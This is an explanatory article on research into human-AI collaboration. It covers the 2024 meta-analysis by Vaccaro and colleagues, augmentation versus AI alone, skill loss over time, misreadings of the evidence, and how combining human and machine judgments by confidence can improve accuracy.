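The example assumes that the pharmacist catches six of the ten dangerous errors. The reviewer makes a similar assumption, and the experiments in the meta-analysis can't confirm or refute it. A set of 30 cases has only a 3% chance of containing an error of a kind that occurs once in a thousand. The pharmacy would need about 30,000 prescriptions for each option to distinguish a rate of 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 from a rate of 4. People may well be good at catching absurd mistakes that an AI makes with confidence,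 but they may also stop looking after a few thousand correct answers.

### When the AI can't work alone, or nobody can

If the law or professional ethics requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is augmentation, or whether people do better with the AI than without it. The forecast for augmentation is much better, and about 84% of new results should be positive. In the other results, roughly one in six, people would do worse with the AI, so a clinic that must employ a doctor has good reason to test the tool before buying it.

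The AI's own score is still useful there, because a legislature can act on it even though the clinic can't. If an AI alone would be right in 90% of cases and doctors with AI are right in 80%, the rule requiring a doctor results in ten fewer correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Having someone who is accountable and can explain the decision to the patient may justify that loss, but the people who set the rule ought to know how large it is.

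We can't use the 2024 average to judge tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone, because the meta-analysis excluded them. When a shop owner who can't program builds a website with an AI, it makes sense to compare the result with the realistic alternatives, such as paying a programmer or having no website.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the setups researchers test may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. A typical participant sees a few dozen unfamiliar cases once. An employee may see thousands over several years, can ask a colleague, and often knows things about a customer or patient that the AI isn't given. These differences should improve the combination's performance. Employees also face deadlines and boredom, which should worsen it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

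Performance on one step may matter little to the organisation. If reading scans takes a tenth of the time between a patient's referral and treatment, halving that time shortens the wait by only 5%. Malone told MIT Sloan that the harder problem is redesigning the whole process. In his example, a furniture maker has to consider how to move a finished wardrobe across the factory as well as how to assemble it. Most experiments keep the process fixed and change only the advice.

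Longer use can also change the people using the system. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how collaboration affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance. They cite work by Bastani and colleagues on high-school mathematics, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning.

A loss of skill would distort the usual measurements. Suppose people score 70% alone and 76% with AI when a company introduces it. After two years of relying on it, they still score 76% with it but only 64% without. Measured augmentation has doubled from 6 points to 12, although the company's results are no better and its staff now do worse than before whenever the system fails. To detect this, a researcher needs a comparison group that kept working without AI, or at least a record of how people scored before AI was introduced. If people instead learn from working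 with AI, their unaided scores rise, and measured augmentation can shrink even though everyone improves. A single-session study can't distinguish either case from a stable benefit.

### Common misreadings

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone. This evidence is commonly misread as showing that AI makes people worse at their work. For example, the marketing site Martech Zone wrongly says that, on average, "combining humans and AI produces worse outcomes than either working alone". Some systems do make people worse, but the average is evidence against expecting that of a particular system.

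The experiments hardly tested human oversight in the usual sense, so they don't support the conclusion some people draw that it is useless. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's input and then decided every case, whereas oversight usually means monitoring an automated system, investigating complaints or shutting the system down. Where human-AI combinations did worse than a stronger AI alone, people used its advice poorly, but they may still have had something to contribute.

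A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the combined result. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time overall, 95% when it is confident and 65% when it is unsure, with half the cases of each kind. A person is right 70% of the time, 90% when confident and 50% when unsure, again half and half, and independently of the AI. A rule that follows the person when the AI is unsure and the person is confident, and the AI otherwise, would follow the person in a quarter of cases. Accuracy in those cases would rise from 65% to 90%, which would raise overall accuracy from 80% to about 86%.

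*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found a gain of this kind in real data. It combined judgments with logistic regression, giving more weight to confident ones. In forecasting neuroscience results, adding people to one or more language models consistently improved performance, even though the people were less accurate than the models. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the best diagnoses. A formula combined the judgments in the neuroscience task, whereas a person did so in nearly all the systems behind the 2024 average. That average is therefore a reason to reconsider who or what combines the judgments before deciding to do without the person.

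A human-AI team may do worse than the better of the two alone on a creative task, although Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reported that such teams "showed much potential" on this kind of work. The average gain on creation tasks was 0.19, with an interval that includes zero. If true effects vary as much on these tasks as in the whole sample, about 57% of new results would show synergy. A design studio deciding whether its illustrators should work with an image generator would learn more from a blind test in which clients rate a few hundred pictures made each way.
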